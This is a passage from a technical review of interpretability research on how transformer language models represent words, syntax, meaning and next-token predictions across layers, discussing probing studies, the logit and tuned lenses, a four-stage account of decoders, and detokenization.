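A linear probe identified English lemmas with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, and accuracy declined with depth. The encoder DeBERTa-v3-large had the steepest decline in English, from 0.9 to 0.3, while the decoder Pythia-6.9B stayed fairly accurate in its deeper layers. Accuracy fell as low as 0.25 in Turkish, but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Russian. DeBERTa-v3's training task may explain its steep decline. Like ELECTRA, it was trained to detect replaced tokens, so its last layer never has to recover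 a particular word.

For inflection, by contrast, accuracy in English stayed at 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. Accuracy was lowest in Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes, at 0.85 to 0.92.

Li and Subramani also gave each word a random label, as in the control tasks described earlier. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lemmas. Low selectivity is expected for lemmas, because a lemma is almost an arbitrary label that a probe has to memorize for each word. The decline in lemma accuracy therefore mostly measures how hard it becomes to tell which word the vector came from.

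It is less clear whether deeper layers lose this information or only store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Li and Subramani report that probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than linear ones and that their accuracy declined less. But in their comparison across languages, the linear probes scored 0.2 to 0.5 higher at identifying lemmas. The probes with a hidden layer had only 64 hidden neurons to separate thousands of lemmas, which may have limited their accuracy. In the abstract of the published version, Li and Subramani say only that word identity weakens with depth.

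### Why inflection is not a pipeline step

A probe can read inflection from the first layers to the last, so these results don't show a pipeline step, in which a layer adds a label that was missing before. Much of the information is in the word itself. For example, "walked" is a past form in nearly any sentence.

The expected layer is unreliable for a property whose score curve is flat. Its formula divides by the total gain, which is then close to zero, so a little noise in the final score could move the result to almost any layer.

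The layers may still compute some information about inflection. "Put" can be present or past tense, and a reader can tell which only from context. If few words are ambiguous in this way, a probe could get most of them wrong in the early layers and still have an average accuracy above 0.9. Li and Subramani did not examine these words separately, which one could do with a split like Kunz and Kuhlmann's between usual and unusual part-of-speech tags.

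Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection by adding a direction to its vector. This usually changed the probe's prediction almost completely, with an average effect of 0.9 to 1.0. In the Qwen2.5 models, the effect dropped to 0.6 to 0.7 at some layers, although inflection remained easy to read there. A single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation between vectors in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen2.5 models, while in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B it takes 240 directions to account for 50%. The added direction may have had less effect in Qwen2.5 because it was small compared with this dominant direction. These experiments measured the effect on a probe, not on the model's output, so they don't show that the models use inflection at any particular layer.

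### Early syntax and middle syntax

*Echoes of BERT* places syntax in the early layers, but most probing studies find it in the middle. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. The 56 probing studies that gave a location most often found syntax easiest to detect in the middle layers. These studies usually described the signal as stronger there, not as confined to those layers. Graichen and colleagues add that what counts as a "middle" or an "upper" layer is somewhat subjective and varies between studies.

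The review is also weaker evidence about decoders than its size suggests, because BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Graichen and colleagues found hardly any studies that only probe decoders, though some studies that intervene on decoders also include a probe.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the layer where a property first becomes available and the layer where it is clearest. "Syntax" also covers properties that need different amounts of context. *Derivational Probing* separates small phrases from the overall structure of a clause, using a structural probe. This kind of probe learns a matrix $B$ that places words at distances matching their distances in a dependency tree:

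$$d(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

In "The concert caused a major stir", the path from "the" to "stir" goes through "concert" and "caused", so the target distance is 3. Once the probe is trained, an algorithm links the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links, ignoring their labels and directions.

The links inside "the concert" and "a major stir" belong to the small phrases, while those from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" make up the main structure. The researchers used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences to calculate an expected layer for each group. In both the 12-layer and the 24-layer BERT, the main structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested. BERT therefore seems to build syntax from small phrases up to the main structure, and a test of short phrases will give an earlier layer than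 a test of whole clauses.

Distance between words probably accounts for some of this. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for a dependency rises with its length. Words linked by the main structure are often further apart than words within a phrase. In the example, "a" and "major" are one or two words from "stir", while "caused" is three words away.

The researchers also tested subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the model has to ignore the nearer noun. They report that the layer at which the main structure formed was related to whether BERT preferred the correct verb, even when the final tree was right. This goes beyond reading a label from a vector because it connects the timing to the model's behaviour. However, the 12-layer BERT got 984 of 1,000 sentences right, which leaves only 16 failures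 for comparison. The researchers also did not change the timing to see whether agreement changed with it.

The main experiments use only BERT because this method doesn't transfer easily to decoders. At "concert", a decoder has not yet seen "caused", so the link between them can only appear in the vector at "caused" or later. A decoder therefore has to build a tree word by word as well as layer by layer, while an encoder can build it across the whole sentence from one layer to the next.

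### Good probe scores and weak grammar

Graichen and colleagues also compared probing with tests of behaviour. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the success rate didn't differ much between kinds of grammar. Publication bias may partly explain the high rate.

The models' behaviour varied far more. The BLiMP benchmark presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Across the models in the review, median scores were above 85% for agreement but below 75% for phenomena closer to meaning, such as which nouns a pronoun can refer to. Graichen and colleagues conclude that good probing results are not a reliable measure of how well a model represents syntax or whether it uses it. They cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found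 that probing for syntax fails to explain how models do on targeted grammar tests.

A decoder could therefore show the same order of probing results as BERT and still handle the later items in that order poorly.

### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, looked for syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. Most of their measurements need no trained classifier. For syntax, they collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care".

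They then checked whether the originals and their partners were arranged in the same way. For each original, they found the most similar other original, and ranked that sentence's partner by its closeness to the first sentence's partner. They did the same in the other direction. If $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\bar{r}$ is the average rank in both directions, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{2\bar{r}}{N}$$

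The similarity is close to 1 if nearest neighbours match and about 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 means the matching neighbour is on average the 300th closest.

When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not clearly drop until the last layer. They found broadly the same patterns in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, although in Gemma semantic similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

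Syntax is therefore readable at earlier layers than meaning. But the syntactic signal does not fade once meaning becomes readable, so these results provide no evidence of a syntactic stage that ends before a semantic one begins.

How the sentence pairs were built also favours this result. Sentences with the same sequence of word classes tend to have articles and prepositions in the same positions, which a model can represent before doing any parsing. Paraphrases were meant to differ in wording and structure, so their representations differ until the model has combined the words. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the token vectors, which removes most information about word order, syntactic similarity dropped, though it stayed above 0.4 throughout. Some of the early syntactic signal probably reflects only the order of word classes.

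They next tried to separate the two kinds of information. Averaging the vectors of sentences with the same word-class sequence gave a syntax direction for each sentence, and averaging its translations into six languages gave a meaning direction. They removed these directions with the same projection formula that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. One test was a probe that had to identify the word-class sequence. The other measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest to a sentence. Each figure is for the best layer:

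| Direction removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax of a random sequence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In these tests, syntactic and semantic information could be separated almost completely. The separation was less clear on the similarity measure. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity nearly unchanged, but removing syntax lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the syntax direction also contains information that a sentence's meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. This explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, it is odd that removing the same direction slightly improved the search for paraphrases.

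The directions also show how much of a sentence vector is syntax or meaning at each layer. Syntax has a larger share than meaning in the first layers and a smaller share in the central layers. Together they account for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the central layers, so this comparison leaves out most of what the vectors contain. All the sentences were in English and had ten words or fewer, so they didn't include the long-distance links that pushed coreference to later layers in BERT.

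*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) finds a similar progression without labelled probes. It classifies tokens as attracting or repelling "magnets" by a geometric property of their vectors. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, function words such as "the" and "of" are overwhelmingly repelling, and the correlation between the property and a token's syntactic type reaches 0.8. The pattern weakens in deeper layers, and the paper reports hints of semantics late in the models. The geometric measure avoids the objection that a probe may learn the distinction itself rather than find it in the model's vectors. But function words can largely be identified from the token alone, so the strongest correlation concerns a distinction that needs little context.

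*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The features specific to English mostly concerned punctuation, function words and word parts at layers 0 and 2, longer phrases and clauses at layers 4 and 8, and style, dialogue and discourse at layer 15. This gives some support to the idea that models process discourse in later layers. But the evidence relies on descriptions of each feature written by people or models, which are much less precise than a score on a coreference task.

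### The same words in encoders and decoders

Few of these studies compare encoders and decoders on the same material. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff compared them on 58 properties of English words, most taken from human ratings and reaction times. The properties include how often a word occurs, how pleasant it is and how strongly people associate it with touch or smell. The five encoders have 24 layers each, and the five decoders have 24 to 64 layers and up to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they used linear regression to predict each property from the word's vector.

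Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated an average relative depth for each property, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeded that of the worst layer. Weighting by raw scores would have pulled the averages towards the middle. Word frequency came early, and properties such as concreteness and pleasantness came later. When they ranked the 58 properties by depth in each model, the rank correlation was above 0.3 for every pair of models and reached more than 0.7 within each architecture. The models share an order, but a correlation of 0.3 leaves room for many differences. The properties also overlap, and ten are frequency counts from different collections of text. However, the correlations persisted when the researchers left out frequency and a measure of how varied a word's contexts are.

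How the vectors were extracted made about as much difference as the choice of model. Tikhomirova and Wulff fed in each word alone, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word...?", or in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the resulting vectors. Words fed in alone gave later and sharper peaks. With context, large parts of the network reached 80% to 90% of the best score, so the order reflects small differences between layers that perform almost equally well.

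The last layers of decoders were rarely the best place to read these properties. Measured by selectivity, here the probe's score minus its score on shuffled values, the best layer was in the final fifth of the layers in 0.9% of cases for decoders and 7.4% for encoders. With raw scores, the shares were 0.5% and 29.7%. The shuffled scores were negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting them raises the score most in the layers where the probe fitted noise worst. The choice of score therefore largely determines how often the best layer is near the top in encoders, but it makes little difference in decoders, where the decline near the output is a firmer result.

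### Which parts carry over

The best-supported part of the order in decoders is that information about the word itself is easiest to read near the start. Lemma accuracy was highest at layers 0 to 2, within the first 17% of a 12-layer model and the first 6% of a 32-layer one. Syntax can also be read early, but its signal often stays strong through the middle layers or peaks there. Meaning shared between paraphrases becomes clear in the central layers. The evidence that discourse comes late is much weaker and consists of the eight-task abstract and the descriptions of features at layer 15.

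These results do not show that decoder models follow the full order that Tenney and colleagues reported, with separate places for parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. *Echoes of BERT* groups entities with semantics in the middle, and neither the DeepSeek experiments nor the word ratings test semantic roles or coreference. A decoder could match the coarse order and still place those four steps differently.

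Several objections to the BERT results largely apply to decoders too. The layer with the best score can differ from the layer that adds the information, tasks involving words that are far apart tend to rank later, and the model may not use a property that a probe can detect. Niu and colleagues doubted that layer depth was the best way to explain BERT, partly because they found stronger regularities in which tokens their probe relied on. Token position matters even more in a decoder, because an average taken at a pronoun would miss any processing of the pronoun that depends on a later word.

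## The four-stage account of decoder models

Accounts of stages in decoder models mostly start from the model's task, predicting the next token, rather than from linguistic labels. The vectors at a decoder's middle layers have the same width as those at its last layer, so the output matrix can turn any of them into scores for the next token. The four-stage account draws on such scores from the middle layers and on an informal survey of what individual neurons respond to.

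### The logit lens

The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who called it the logit lens. To apply it to layer 12 of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, one runs a text through the model and saves the vector at some position after that layer. One then applies the final normalization, the output matrix and softmax, as if layer 12 were the last. If $F_m$ is everything that layer $m$ adds to the stream, the model's real logits and the lens's logits are

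$$u = W_U\,\text{LN}\left(h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} F_m\right), \qquad u^{\text{lens}}_\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The lens therefore gives the prediction that the model would make if all the later layers added nothing.

When the input was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, the guesses at the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Guesses at the next layers were words of the right part of speech, and they improved in later layers. After "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", one early guess was "oreceptor", which was later replaced by "oregressive". The model's final choice was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers, but the timing varied. In a text that contains "when people say plasma" twice, the second "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers.

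A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then give nonsense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the simplest option is to keep the format the same. Training also usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

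### The tuned lens

Neither reason guarantees that a middle layer uses the same format as the last one, and in some models it doesn't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. The lens was also biased towards some tokens over others. If the final layer gives "the" an average probability of 5% over many texts and the lens gives it 1%, the lens is biased against "the", whatever it predicts in individual sentences. The KL divergence between the two average distributions was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

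Belrose and colleagues give two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out. Different layers may also represent the same information in different directions, which they call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

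For example, a middle layer might store the evidence for "Toronto" in the first entry of its vector, while the output matrix reads it from the second. The matrix $A_\ell$ can swap the two entries, and $b_\ell$ can supply the missing average. Training keeps the model frozen and minimizes the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, so the lens also learns to reproduce the model's mistakes. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and gave the correct next token a higher probability on average.

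The choice of lens matters because Lad and colleagues use the logit lens to locate where the model starts to predict. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared the logit lens with a trained lens on the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. At layer 1, the trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final choice at about 20% of positions, while the logit lens's almost never did until the last part of the network. A late improvement in the logit lens's predictions may therefore partly reflect the vectors moving into the output format rather than the model starting to predict.

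A trained lens can err in the other direction, as probes can. Even at layer 1, its matrix could be trained to predict "York" after "New" independently of the model's own computation. Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relied on the same information as the model by removing directions from layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes it less likely that the lens's predictions come from its own training rather than from the model, at least at that layer.

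### Early, middle and late neurons

The idea of detokenization had appeared earlier in *Softmax Linear Units*, an Anthropic study of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted each neuron to respond to one recognizable thing, so they trained decoders with a new activation function in the MLP blocks, $\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, in which large values suppress small ones. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Evaluators spent a minute or two on the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, and found a plausible single explanation for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was much smaller in the largest model.

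In models with 16 to 64 layers, the neurons' roles seemed to change with depth. Many early neurons responded to words made of several tokens. For example, one fired on the "ing" of "Trending" when the tokenizer had split the word in two. Other early neurons each responded to "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract features, and one responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

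Some late neurons did the reverse of the early ones, turning words back into tokens. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time. Elhage and colleagues call this re-tokenization. A decoder needs something like this because it can represent a whole word internally but outputs only one token at a time.

They describe this layout as "very preliminary". They picked the examples during open-ended exploration and did not compare them systematically with neurons in ordinary models. In a later note, they said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, because a neuron may respond to other things when it fires weakly.

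### The four stages

Lad and colleagues kept detokenization as the first stage and split the late layers into two stages, one that forms a prediction and one that adjusts it. Their evidence includes two types of neuron. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a specific set of tokens, and suppression neurons lower them.

| Stage | Proposed function | Observable signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers does severe damage; attention does much of the work |
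| Feature engineering | Builds features of each token that depend on its context | Probe accuracy and the effects of patching rise, with little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Combines many components to turn features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the output distribution starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Removes obsolete features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons appear, the distribution narrows and the MLP blocks' outputs grow |

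Re-tokenization has no exact equivalent in the table, though prediction ensembling comes closest. The published version calls the last stage "residual calibration" instead of "residual sharpening", which changes what the stage could include. Sharpening narrows a distribution, while calibration can make a model more or less confident. The abstract's description of the stage's function stayed the same. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) also describes a separate phase in the upper layers that corrects the model's confidence.

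The hypothesis rests on 16 models:

| Family | Models | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 12 to 48 |
| Pythia | 4 | 410 million to 6.9 billion | 24 to 32 |
| Phi | 3 | 1.3 to 2.7 billion | 24 to 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | 1 to 3 billion | 16 to 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 to 3 billion | 24 to 36 |

Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, while GPT-2, Phi and Llama run them one after the other, so the trends they share don't depend on this difference. All 16 models are small by current standards. Acevedo and colleagues compared syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the largest of the 16.

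### Blocks of similar layers

Lad and colleagues also looked for groups of layers directly, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure compares how two layers arrange the same set of texts. For each layer, one takes the vector of each text's last token, subtracts the average vector, and calculates the dot product of every pair of texts. If $K$ and $M$ are the resulting tables of dot products for two layers, then

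$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If each vector were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two layers. Lad and colleagues used a version that corrects for the limited number of texts. Because rotation doesn't affect the score, CKA partly avoids the logit lens's problem with changing formats.

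In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, a chart of the CKA between every pair of layers showed square blocks. Layers within a block were more similar to each other than to layers outside it. Other models showed similar trends. Lad and colleagues interpret the blocks as groups of adjacent layers that share a type of computation.

However, a few unusually large entries in the vectors could produce such blocks. Belrose and colleagues used a related measure to compare the layers of Pythia 12B and found that layer 4 introduced two entries that dominated the comparison. Without those entries, the vectors changed smoothly with depth. CKA also gives the most weight to directions with large variation, so some of the block edges in Pythia 2.8B may have the same cause.

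### What would count as a stage

A strict definition of stages requires a layer or narrow range of layers where one stage ends and the next begins. A looser definition requires each stage to perform an operation that the others don't. The weakest definition requires only that averages over many tokens change in a regular order.

The four-stage account doesn't meet the strict definition. Lad and colleagues call their boundaries approximate. Lombardo and colleagues used an explicit procedure to find boundaries in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They identified the directions that a trained lens corrects most strongly at each layer and measured how much these overlap from one layer to the next. The overlap rises, levels off and then falls, and the two bends in the curve divide the network into three phases, which take up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers on average.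 In their interpretation, the model first collects candidates for the next token, then chooses between them, and finally converts the chosen token to the format the output matrix requires.

These boundaries don't match those of the four stages. The middle of the network, where Lad and colleagues place the turn from features to prediction, is well inside the longest of the three phases. The procedure also can't determine the number of phases, because it always searches for one bend in each half of the curve. It is more useful for showing how the phases grow with depth. In Qwen2.5, ten extra layers add about one layer to the first phase, nine to the second and none to the third. If the four stages grow the same way, their boundaries will shift in relative depth as models get deeper. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, similarly report that detokenization takes one to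 five layers in some models and five to ten in others, depending on how the model encodes token positions.

The claim that the stages perform distinct operations has better support, but not for all four stages. Combining the pieces of a word is clearly different from raising the score of the next token. The last two stages differ mostly in their proportions of prediction and suppression neurons. Both kinds occur in many of the same layers, and suppression neurons become the majority only near the end. The evidence for feature engineering shows that useful information is present but does not identify the operation that produces it.

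The account fits the weakest definition best. Several of its measures, averaged over as many as a million tokens, follow similar curves across the model families. But a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual tokens. If half of all tokens switched from feature building to prediction at layer 8 and half at layer 16, the average would suggest a transition between those layers that no token went through.

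*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle function words such as "of" in early layers but need later layers for content words, recalled facts and reasoning. According to the paper, early layers predict common tokens as statistical guesses, which later layers heavily revise. If tokens reach each stage at different depths, a single boundary for all tokens would be an artefact of averaging, even if each token went through distinct stages.

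### Refinement or specialized circuits

The question of boundaries is part of an older dispute about networks whose layers add to a running total. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that successive layers in image-recognition networks of this kind improve an estimate of the same features instead of computing new ones. They cited other researchers' experiments, in which removing almost any layer from such a network did little harm, and even reordering many layers increased the error only gradually. In an older type of network, removing any layer raised the error on a ten-way classification task to about 90%, which is no better than guessing.

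Greff and colleagues define a stage as a group of layers that refine one level of representation. Their estimates should be right on average and become less variable from layer to layer. In a 50-layer image network, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank within each stage. The networks' designers had set the boundaries by changing the size of the representation between stages. A transformer's residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so researchers must infer any boundaries from the trained model.

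On the refinement view, each layer of a decoder improves a provisional prediction of the next token. Belrose and colleagues favour this view because the tuned lens's predictions tend to approach the final output smoothly. In its pure form, the view implies that there are no boundaries between stages and that neighbouring layers should be largely interchangeable.

The opposing view is that models contain circuits, small groups of components with specific jobs. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This would help with the second "plasma". If a later component in a circuit needs the output of an earlier one, their order matters, and removing either should harm a particular ability. On this view, transitions should be sharp, but they could occur at different depths for different circuits,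 so it doesn't predict four stages shared by every task.

Lad and colleagues combine the two views, with refinement within stages and a change of operation between them. They swapped adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared each block's output with the outputs in the intact model. In the region they assign to feature engineering, an MLP block moved one place earlier produced an output more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output, as expected if these layers refine a shared result. From about halfway, MLP blocks produced their usual outputs even when moved, and these had little in common with their neighbours' outputs, which suggests more specialized work. The attention blocks were less consistent between the two models, becoming less alike in the second half of Pythia but more alike in GPT-2.

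This change near the middle is the best evidence for a boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. However, deleting a single layer does the most damage at the two ends of the network and little on either side of the midpoint. A transition spread over many layers would explain both results, since no single layer would be essential to it.

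## Detokenization in the first layers

Llama 2's vocabulary has a single token for "advanced", but researchers can also feed the model the word as two tokens, "ad|vanced" or "advance|d". Busigin and Pinter compared the model's next-token predictions after each split with those after the whole word. After "ad|vanced", the model made almost the same predictions, such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet". The model also failed on "show|n" but not on "sh|own", so in both cases it failed on the split that looks more sensible to an English speaker.

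Models can usually handle text split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction-tuned models kept as much as 93.4% of their performance on 20 benchmarks when the text was split into randomly chosen tokens, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. A model must therefore combine the fragments of a word somewhere. A decoder can represent the whole word only at its last fragment, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones.

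### Neurons for phrases and heads for fragments

Elhage and colleagues found early neurons that responded to words made of several tokens, but they judged each neuron by the texts that activated it most strongly. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test on the Pythia models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They took 21 two-word phrases with a meaning of their own, such as "social security", and searched for neurons that fired on the phrase but not on "social" followed by another word or "security" preceded by another word. For each phrase, many individual neurons distinguished the phrase from these other uses almost perfectly.

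On a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A model can still identify a phrase by combining several of them. Suppose three neurons each fire at strength 1 on "social security" and on a hundred other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else in this way. Sharing neurons lets a layer recognize far more phrases than it has neurons, and it causes little confusion because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers use these neurons.

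A neuron can respond to a phrase only if attention has already brought information from the earlier token to the later one. To find heads that do this, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed a word, such as "refurbishments", with inputs that did not end in such a word. In one early head of Pythia 2.8B, the last fragment of the word attended most strongly to the first, a pattern missing from the other inputs. They also measured how much attention went to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Attention was heavily concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers and became less local with depth. Because any processing of short phrases needs local attention, this average is weak evidence of detokenization in particular.

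### Recovering a word from its last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at a word's last fragment comes to represent the whole word. Most of their results are for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens to make nonwords, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier, which labels each vector by its four nearest neighbours, could barely distinguish words from nonwords in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last fragment, even though those earlier fragments also often occur together, so it was probably not just detecting common sequences of tokens.

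They then split words that normally have a single token, such as "ca|ts", and compared the last fragment's vector with every vector in the embedding matrix. At layer 15, the closest match was the whole word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports similar results for text split into single characters, although its measure can overcount because it accepts a token that appears anywhere in the sequence.

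Words without a token of their own have no embedding to match, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector of the word's last fragment into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the whole word. It did for 64% of words when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, the model did not write the word with the vector from any layer.

In the same model, results peak at layers 5 to 7 in one test and at layer 15 in the other. The tests used different words. The first also required a vector that resembles an input embedding, while the second required only one that the rest of the model can use.

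MLP blocks seem to supply much of the whole-word vector. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eat|ing", found the few MLP outputs that matched the whole word, and removed them. The rate at which the stream matched the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. Part of this drop follows from the method, since removing vectors that resemble a word makes the sum resemble it less. A second test avoids this problem by splitting a country's name in two and checking whether the model can still name the capital. The model was correct 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after removal of the outputs that matched the country's name.

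They also added the recovered vectors to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary as new tokens and briefly trained only the new entries. Next-token accuracy on English Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% before. The model can therefore use these vectors in place of the original fragments.

### Fading information about the fragments

If the last fragment's vector comes to represent the whole word, the separate fragments might become harder to identify from it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n|ort|he|astern", and no piece means north or east. At the last token of such words, and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on current and previous tokens dropped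 sharply in the early layers. Accuracy also fell with depth at other positions, but much more gradually. The first and middle tokens of names didn't show the same sharp drop, which makes it less likely that the probes were just bad at names.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. In the repetition test, Llama-2-7B generated all the fragments of most words from a single vector, so that vector must still determine them. The information has more likely changed into a form that a linear probe trained on ordinary tokens can't decode.

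Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the drop to find the word-like units in a text. The drop is clear on average, but it detected individual words poorly. Their method scores a sequence higher when the probability of a correct answer falls between layers 1 and 9 for tokens inside the sequence, and lower when that probability falls for tokens outside it. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2% of all such words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

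### The first attention layer of GPT-2

A model's weights can show which tokens a head tends to connect before anyone runs a text through it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for the smallest GPT-2, where the first attention layer receives only token embeddings $e$ and position embeddings $p$. Leaving out terms that don't affect the weights, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

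$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

before the usual scaling. $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from its query bias, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation used in normalization. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The one with $e_i$ and $e_j$ depends on which tokens are present, and two others depend on their positions.

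With "iens" as the current token, they calculated the token term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" ranked first and "Al" second, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top matches included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then tested whether the term was higher for tokens that often precede the current one in web text than for other tokens. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen token from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance level. Head 7 averaged 0.88, and the other 11 heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Frequent pairs also include ordinary neighbouring words, so a high score does not show that a head responds only to word fragments.

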